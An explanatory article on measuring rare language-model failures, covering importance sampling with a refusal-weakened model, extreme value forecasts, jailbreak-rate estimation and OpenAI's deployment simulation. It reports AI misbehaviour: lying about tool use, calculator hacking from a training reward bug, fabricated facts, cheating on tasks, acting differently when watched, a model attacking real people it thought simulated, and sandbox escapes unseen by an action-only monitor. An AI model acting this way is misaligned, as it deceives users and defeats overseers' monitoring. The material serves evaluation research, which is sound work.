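A failure can be rare because few people send the query that triggers it, or because the model seldom fails on a query that many people send. Jones and colleagues describe each query by its elicitation probability, the probability that the model produces a specified behaviour when it answers that query once. The failure rate per message is then the average elicitation probability over all the queries that people send.

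The hypothetical assistant's rate of one serious failure in 10 million messages could arise in several ways, and each needs a different kind of test:

| Elicitation probabilities | What a tester would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million for every query | Ask anything, about 10 million times |
| 1 in 1,000 for one query in 10,000, zero for the rest | Find one of those queries and ask it about 1,000 times |
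| 100% for one query in 10 million, zero for the rest | Find that query and ask it once |

Most safety tests sample only one or a few outputs per query, so they easily miss failures that a query triggers only rarely.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests miss. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with no tricks added to get past a model's safeguards, and put each one to five models 10,000 times. A grading model scored every answer for harmfulness. The table compares the results with those from a single answer in which the model always picks the likeliest next token:

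| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to frontier models with more safety training and separate filters. But the gap between the columns matters for any model whose output is partly random. A service that handles a billion messages a day may well receive a common request 10,000 times, even though no single user is likely to send it that often.

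### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, and 10,000 is still too few if the elicitation probability is one in a million. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, drawing the answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often.

To alter the model, they compare its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that is associated with refusing. Weakening the activations along this direction makes the model refuse less often, and the researchers can choose by how much. Each harmful answer x from the altered model then counts as

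w(x) = P(x from the original model) / P(x from the altered model),

and both probabilities come directly from the models.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model does so in 20% of tries. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 2,000 times likelier from the altered model, so each has a weight of 0.0005. Out of 500 samples, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is

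100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001.

The relative error is about 9%. Plain sampling would need more than a million answers to do as well.

Real weights vary far more, because the altered model makes some harmful answers much more likely and others only slightly more likely. Angell and colleagues limit this variation by blending the two models' probabilities for each token, or by letting the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest. In the second case, the weight depends only on the first few tokens, because later tokens have the same probability under both methods of sampling. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the queries.

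The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to match its results. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The researchers tested each with 20 harmless but leading questions. The gain was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

The comparison tests the method only down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. A rarer failure will often not appear in 10,000 plain samples, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries that produced no failures in those samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and these depend on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. If the original model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice because it misreads a dose, weakening its tendency to refuse won't make that mistake more common, and the estimate will probably miss it.

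The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually don't have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model without altering it. They start many answers, pause periodically, and give more of the remaining samples to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the failure. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly modify answers, favouring those that a grader scores as closer to the event. They demonstrated this on the readability of stories from a very small model, so its value for safety failures is less certain.

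Both approaches need a measure of how close a partial answer is to failing. The ideal measure would be the probability that the answer will eventually fail. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, before the first token that probability is the number the tester is trying to find. In practice, testers use a rougher measure and rely on the weights to correct for it.

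### Small changes in wording

An accurate elicitation probability for one query may be a poor guide to the probability for the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without asking it to defeat any safeguards. For a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from zero to 14%.

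The researchers checked this by plain sampling on 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. A user can therefore face a far higher risk than the developer measured just by phrasing a request differently.

A developer needs to know the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities, and especially its upper end. If a share F(τ) of queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

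1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. They split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both parts, which made the task easier than predicting new requests. The calculation also can't predict an elicitation probability higher than the highest in the sample. If none of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability above 1%, the estimated share above 1% is zero, and the formula predicts that no query will ever exceed 1%.

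### Extreme value theory

To go further, the developer has to extrapolate. Extreme value theory is the mathematics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it, for example, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Just as the average of many independent draws tends towards a normal distribution, the largest draw, suitably rescaled, tends under fairly general conditions towards one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel distribution.

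Jones and colleagues apply this to a score calculated from each query's elicitation probability p:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score increases with p and has no upper or lower limit. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries with a score above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is large:

S(ψ) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, we set S equal to 1/n, which gives

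ψ_n = μ + β log n.

Write p_n for the corresponding elicitation probability. Since −log p = e^(−ψ), converting back gives

−log p_n = e^(−μ) × n^(−β).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p_n by a constant factor. Jones and colleagues estimate μ and β by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.

Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries. One query in 100 exceeds 10^−6, and one in 1,000 exceeds 10^−4. In powers of ten, −log p has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase:

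| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ p_n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A test with one output per query would almost certainly have found no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will typically include one that fails about once in 15 tries. (The worst of n queries exceeds p_n about 63% of the time.)

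The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the developer had measured 0.00003 at 1,000 queries instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 1 million would have been 0.012 instead of 0.065. The choice of the Gumbel family is also partly a guess. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls as a power of the amount of optimisation, because drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. Even if the theory holds for very large samples, a developer can't be sure that ten scores out of 1,000 are far enough into the tail for it to apply.

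### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a model write 100,000 queries meant to elicit harmful information. They then used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these experiments, they defined the elicitation probability as the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because they could calculate it without sampling.

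"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" forecasts three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. Aggregate risk can be high even if no query is especially dangerous, since a million queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in a million have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

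As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the queries in the evaluation set, which they call the log-normal method. The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
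| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The log-normal method does worst on behaviour frequency because it extrapolates from typical queries to the most dangerous ones. A modest error in the tail then causes a very large error in the estimated number of queries beyond a threshold.

With 900 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all the settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. These misses are less alarming because nearly all the probabilities were tiny and no average error was above 0.02 in absolute terms. But a developer can't tell from one forecast whether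 it is one of the bad ones.

The Gumbel-tail method produced underestimates 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous, since they encourage a developer to release a model that will fail more often than expected. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a scoring rule for estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion, notes that overestimates create false alarms and misdirect auditors' effort. Jones and colleagues found in a related experiment that their overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation.

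The rows on misaligned choices come from a different experiment, in which the researchers had a model generate about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, they asked multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were much more accurate than for misuse, but those of behaviour frequency were slightly less accurate. A model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it would do with real tools.

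A third experiment was closer to ordinary use. The researchers sampled up to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten. For some topics, at least one deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but no evaluation query did. The forecast was above 50% in 75% of these cases.

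In all of these tests, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. Jones and colleagues argue that going further takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the hypothetical assistant handles a billion messages a day, so a forecast from 1,000 queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million to cover just the first day. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. It won't if one query in 100,000 belongs to a separate class that nearly always causes a failure. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, and their existence can't be inferred from the other queries.

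### Ordinary and hostile users together

Most people who use a chatbot never try to misuse it, so its failure rate depends partly on how many do. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to violate its safety rules, for a population where a fraction η of users are hostile. It uses subset simulation, which needs a measure of how close each case is to failure. Traffic engineers can use the time to collision, but conversations have no obvious equivalent. *SCARCE* takes its measure from the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is safe. It scores each answer by its position along a single direction in those activations, then corrects for the imperfect match between high scores and real jailbreaks.

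An automated attacker simulated the hostile users by sending requests to Llama-3.1-8B and rewriting them after each attempt, for up to 20 turns. Over five turns and several values of η, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates' true error could be larger than 2.6%.

To estimate how often a mixed population of users causes jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues multiply the success rate of the attacks by η, the fraction of users who are hostile. They assume that ordinary users cause practically no jailbreaks. If attacks succeed 10% of the time and one user in 1,000 is hostile, the result is one jailbreak in 10,000. Jailbreaks are rare here mostly because η is small, and the researchers chose η, whereas a real developer would have to estimate it. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and plain sampling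 could estimate a success rate of 5% to within 10% of its value from about 1,900 attacks. Subset simulation would be more useful for a model that resisted nearly every attack.

*SCARCE* also includes a mathematical guarantee that, under its assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability. An estimate of one in 100,000 would therefore support the claim that the true probability is at least one in 2 million. The paper's appendix calls the reported probability an upper bound, but the guarantee doesn't provide the upper bound on the true risk that a developer would need to show that a model is safe.

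### Proven bounds

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The bound is certain to hold, rather than 95% likely to. They treat all the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability, and they search the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When the search reaches text that a grader labels harmful, it adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch, on the assumption that nothing written later can undo the harm. The harmful branches don't overlap, so their total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search chooses branches poorly.

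In one test, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and limited the search to 1,000 tokens. The search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 6 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of about 5%. The true probability could be anywhere between those two bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

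A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous, and the search also produces examples that the developer can use to repair the model. But a bound of zero may mean only that the search missed the harmful answers. To prove an upper bound of one in a million in the same way, the search would have to find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to 99.9999%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^640 possible answers of 128 tokens.

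The proof also depends on the grader being right. In this test, the grader looked for the names of certain chemicals, so it would have counted a refusal that mentioned one of them as harmful.

### Graders that fail more often than the model

Every method in this section needs a grader to decide which answers are failures, and the grader's error rate may be far higher than the failure rate being measured. Suppose a grader catches every serious failure by the hypothetical assistant but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among 10 million answers, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and one real failure. Counting every flagged answer as a failure would make the estimated failure rate about 1,000 times too high.

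People would have to check the answers that the grader flags, because subtracting the expected number of false alarms would not give a reliable count of real failures. Even if the developer knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by about 32 from one sample of 10 million to the next, which is far more than the one real failure in the sample. Checking 1,000 flagged answers is manageable, but a full day of traffic would produce 100,000. Missed failures are harder to correct, because nobody checks the answers that the grader passed.

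False alarms could also explain part of the repeated-sampling results. A grader that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 tries each, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. But if every flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B had been a false alarm, and false alarms were spread evenly, their rate would have been about 1 in 50,000, too low to account for most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. They may not be spread evenly, though, since one model's style of refusing might confuse the grader more than another's.

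Importance sampling can make false alarms worse. In the example with 500 samples, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005, but each refusal has a weight of about 1.25 because refusals are more common in the original model than in the altered one. If the grader mistakes one refusal for a harmful answer, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0026. Testers can guard against this with little effort by reading any flagged answer that has an unusually large weight.

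Wang and colleagues calculate a similar effect for a mix of ordinary and hostile users. When one user in 1,000 is hostile, ordinary answers outnumber answers to attacks by about 1,000 to 1. If ordinary answers cross the threshold for a jailbreak at a thousandth of the rate that answers to attacks do, the estimate will be twice the true figure.

Even with a perfect grader, measured failure rates would depend on how failure is defined. Broadwater compared two small open models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 9,000 answers each. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS. Also counting answers that should have been refusals raised the ratio to 11. Counting gibberish as well lowered it to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced more of it.

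### Users who change their queries

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that the distribution of queries does not shift after release, and therefore that people's queries do not depend on how the model responds. This assumption is wrong for anyone who tries again after a refusal.

Some people repeat the question. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1%, sending it once will probably get a refusal, but sending it 300 times gives a 95% chance of getting the answer at least once. Others reword the question, and the worst of 25 paraphrases was often thousands of times more dangerous than the original. An attacker can look for such a paraphrase deliberately, but a nurse whose legitimate question about an overdose is refused will also rephrase it.

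Once someone finds a query that elicits the failure, other people can copy it. In the earlier example, the worst query in a million has an elicitation probability of 0.065, so it adds only 0.065 expected failures per million messages. If a forum post makes it popular enough to account for one message in 1,000, it will cause an expected 65 failures per million. This increase comes entirely from a change in the distribution of queries, and nobody could have estimated the size of that change from the evaluation set.

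Attackers also invent new methods. When Wang and colleagues applied their estimator to a different style of attack, the old correction factor gave an estimate about 42% too low. Recalculating the factor reduced the error to about 3%, but required labelled examples of the new attacks, which a developer can't collect before that style of attack exists.

Jones and colleagues also suggest using their method to monitor a model after release. The developer would keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities in recent traffic and update the forecast as they rise. This would help with gradual changes, but it might be too slow for a jailbreak that spreads in an afternoon.

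### Tasks with many steps

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from single answers to single questions. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as running programs, reading the results and editing files, and these steps may do damage together even if each one looks harmless. The elicitation probability then has to cover the whole task, including how people and computers respond to the agent.

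Even plain sampling becomes slow, since a rare disaster may appear only once in a million tasks and each task may take hours. The grader would need to inspect what the agent changed as well as what it wrote.

Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending importance sampling to reasoning models and longer conversations, though they tested only models that answer without first reasoning at length. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the probability of the reasoning as well as of the answer. For a conversation, the weight is a product with one factor for each turn. As in long traffic simulations, these factors compound, so a few samples can dominate the estimate. A tester could limit this problem by using the altered model for only one or two steps of a task, but might then miss failures that build up through many small missteps.

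The formula for conversations also requires a simulated user who replies to each answer, while single queries don't need one. If the simulated user gives up after one refusal but real users try five more times, the estimate will be wrong however many conversations the tester samples.

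## Forecasting a model's failure rates by replaying real conversations

Jones and colleagues mostly used model-written queries to forecast failures. A developer with an earlier model already in service can use a better source: people's conversations with that model. In deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, the developer replays these conversations with an unreleased model in place of the earlier one to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

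### The five steps

1. Sample past conversations. The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message, including the old model's earlier replies.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The unreleased model answers the message in place of the old one, in a setting as close to the real product as the developer can make it.
3. Search for new misbehaviour. Auditing software looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
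4. Freeze the measurements and forecast. The developer adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for the model that grades the replies. For each kind, the share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check the forecasts. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the rates.

Because the conversations are a random sample, they don't need reweighting, and nobody has to guess what people will ask. But the replay stops after one reply, so it can't show what users do next, such as rewording a request that the new model has refused. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

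The last step makes the forecast checkable, which few safety tests are, but it doesn't check the graders. A grader that misses half of all fabricated facts before release will miss half of them afterwards too, so the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime and lying about tool use.

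The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay software and froze a second set on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The main analysis uses the second set.

Across the three models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

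| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

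The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly.

Williams and colleagues also compared deployment simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing test did so in 7 (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses involved extremist content, which none of the models produced on its prompts, so the test showed no difference between them. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the existing test 16 times.

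A simpler method, which requires no simulation, is to forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, and by that measure deployment simulation had no overall advantage over the old rates (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to deployment simulation about two times in three. The category figures in Williams and colleagues also give a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 with either the simulation's forecasts or GPT-5.2's rates.

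The result of that comparison depends largely on three categories. Deployment simulation predicted lying about tools far better than the old rate did, but it did far worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't identify those 11 categories before release, and old rates are bound to predict poorly in categories chosen because their rates changed.

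A developer still can't use the old rates to predict that a failure will become more common, while the replay did predict the increase in lying about tools. It would be reasonable to investigate when the replay predicts a large rise. A predicted fall is less reliable, because all five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low.

### Calculator hacking

The worst of those five was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A user may then believe that the answer has a source. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and made up most of that model's deceptive behaviour in deployment. In a December 2025 post, which Jayjader quotes in an online discussion, OpenAI researchers traced it to a bug that had rewarded superficial use of web tools during training.

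Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their auditing software identified calculator hacking, although GPT-5 had not behaved that way. The search would therefore have revealed the problem before release. However, this is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it is weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer ones.

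For GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new, either in the replay or in an audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release. If the software catches every new behaviour that appears at least ten times, the audit rules out new kinds of misalignment more common than about one in 35,000 replies. Misalignment at that rate would still occur about 29,000 times a day at the hypothetical assistant's volume.

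The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.4 itself. A perfectly faithful replay would reproduce the real rates, apart from chance. This gives a third figure to put between the forecast and the actual rate:

forecast / actual = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / actual).

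The first factor measures how much the conversations changed between the two models, and the second measures how far the replay environment differed from the real product. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, forecasts for later models should have fewer large errors.

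Changes in the conversations mattered less here, but the models followed each other within months and did similar jobs. Williams and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although updates to the standing instructions may explain some of that. Sampling only the most recent conversations would probably help.

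### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Replayed conversations should cause less of this, because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or a test. They searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched it for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

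| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means that the model covertly pursues its own goals, and reward hacking means that it earns a good score without doing the intended task. The conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out what ChatGPT could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

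The replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures. This is the strongest argument for the method, even where its forecasts were poor. But these results are for GPT-5.2, and a later model may detect differences that GPT-5.2 did not.

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

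A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, signs of test awareness seemed to influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

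The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with the statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

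*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI. The study looked at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may look more dangerous in a test than it is in use, so a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that tests always make models look safer than they are.

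Models also make the reverse mistake of treating real situations as tests. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

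Much of this research relies on models writing down their reasoning, and so do several of OpenAI's graders. "Fabricated facts", for example, covers cases where the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a model stopped writing such thoughts down, both the forecast and the measured rate would fall while users received the same false answers. This is becoming a practical concern because several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models, 凤凰网 reported. Monitoring a model's actions does not fully replace reading its reasoning. In 45% of the runs where it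 tried to escape the most weakly protected of the institute's simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off got out without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying is harder when the model uses tools as well as writing replies. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. The files and services will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

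Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands
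- a database of requests and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a judging model one real and one simulated run and asked which was real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still be able to distinguish the runs.

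Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones, though the difference was only just within the margin of error. The team then replayed the tasks with GPT-5.5 before its release and forecast that the new model would misbehave more in most categories. Forecasting is harder when a new model approaches a task in a way the old one never did, because the original run is then less useful to the simulator. A new kind of failure may well begin with such a change in approach.

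### Can outsiders use the method?

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

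*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The old conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its real one, though people wrote them more than a year before that model existed. But in the six categories most closely related to agentic work, forecast errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat conversations are short, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages.

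Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judging model found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misalignment, and the two rankings agree on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll caution that Petri's overall scores, like the WildChat ranking, may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. If so, the agreement would not show that ordinary chats can reveal a model's tendency towards serious misbehaviour.

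These results show that public conversations contain useful information, but OpenAI's own staff produced the results, using the safeguards that ChatGPT has in deployment. An outsider who tests a model through its API may be testing it without some of those safeguards. The outsider also needs access before release to make a forecast, and only the developer can later compare that forecast with real traffic.

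### The floor

OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The sample size sets this limit, since the study had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages produces one failure on average and has a 37% chance of producing none.

The hypothetical assistant's serious failure, at 1 in 10 million messages, is 50 times rarer than that. A replay of 200,000 messages would produce 0.02 failures on average, so the developer would have a 98% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, that clean result would be compatible with up to 15,000 serious failures a day, although the true number is 100. Even replaying all 1.3 million conversations in the study would leave an 88% chance of seeing no failures. The behaviours OpenAI forecast are far more common. Unsafe answers about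 self-harm, one of the rarest, occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, 370 times the assistant's failure rate.

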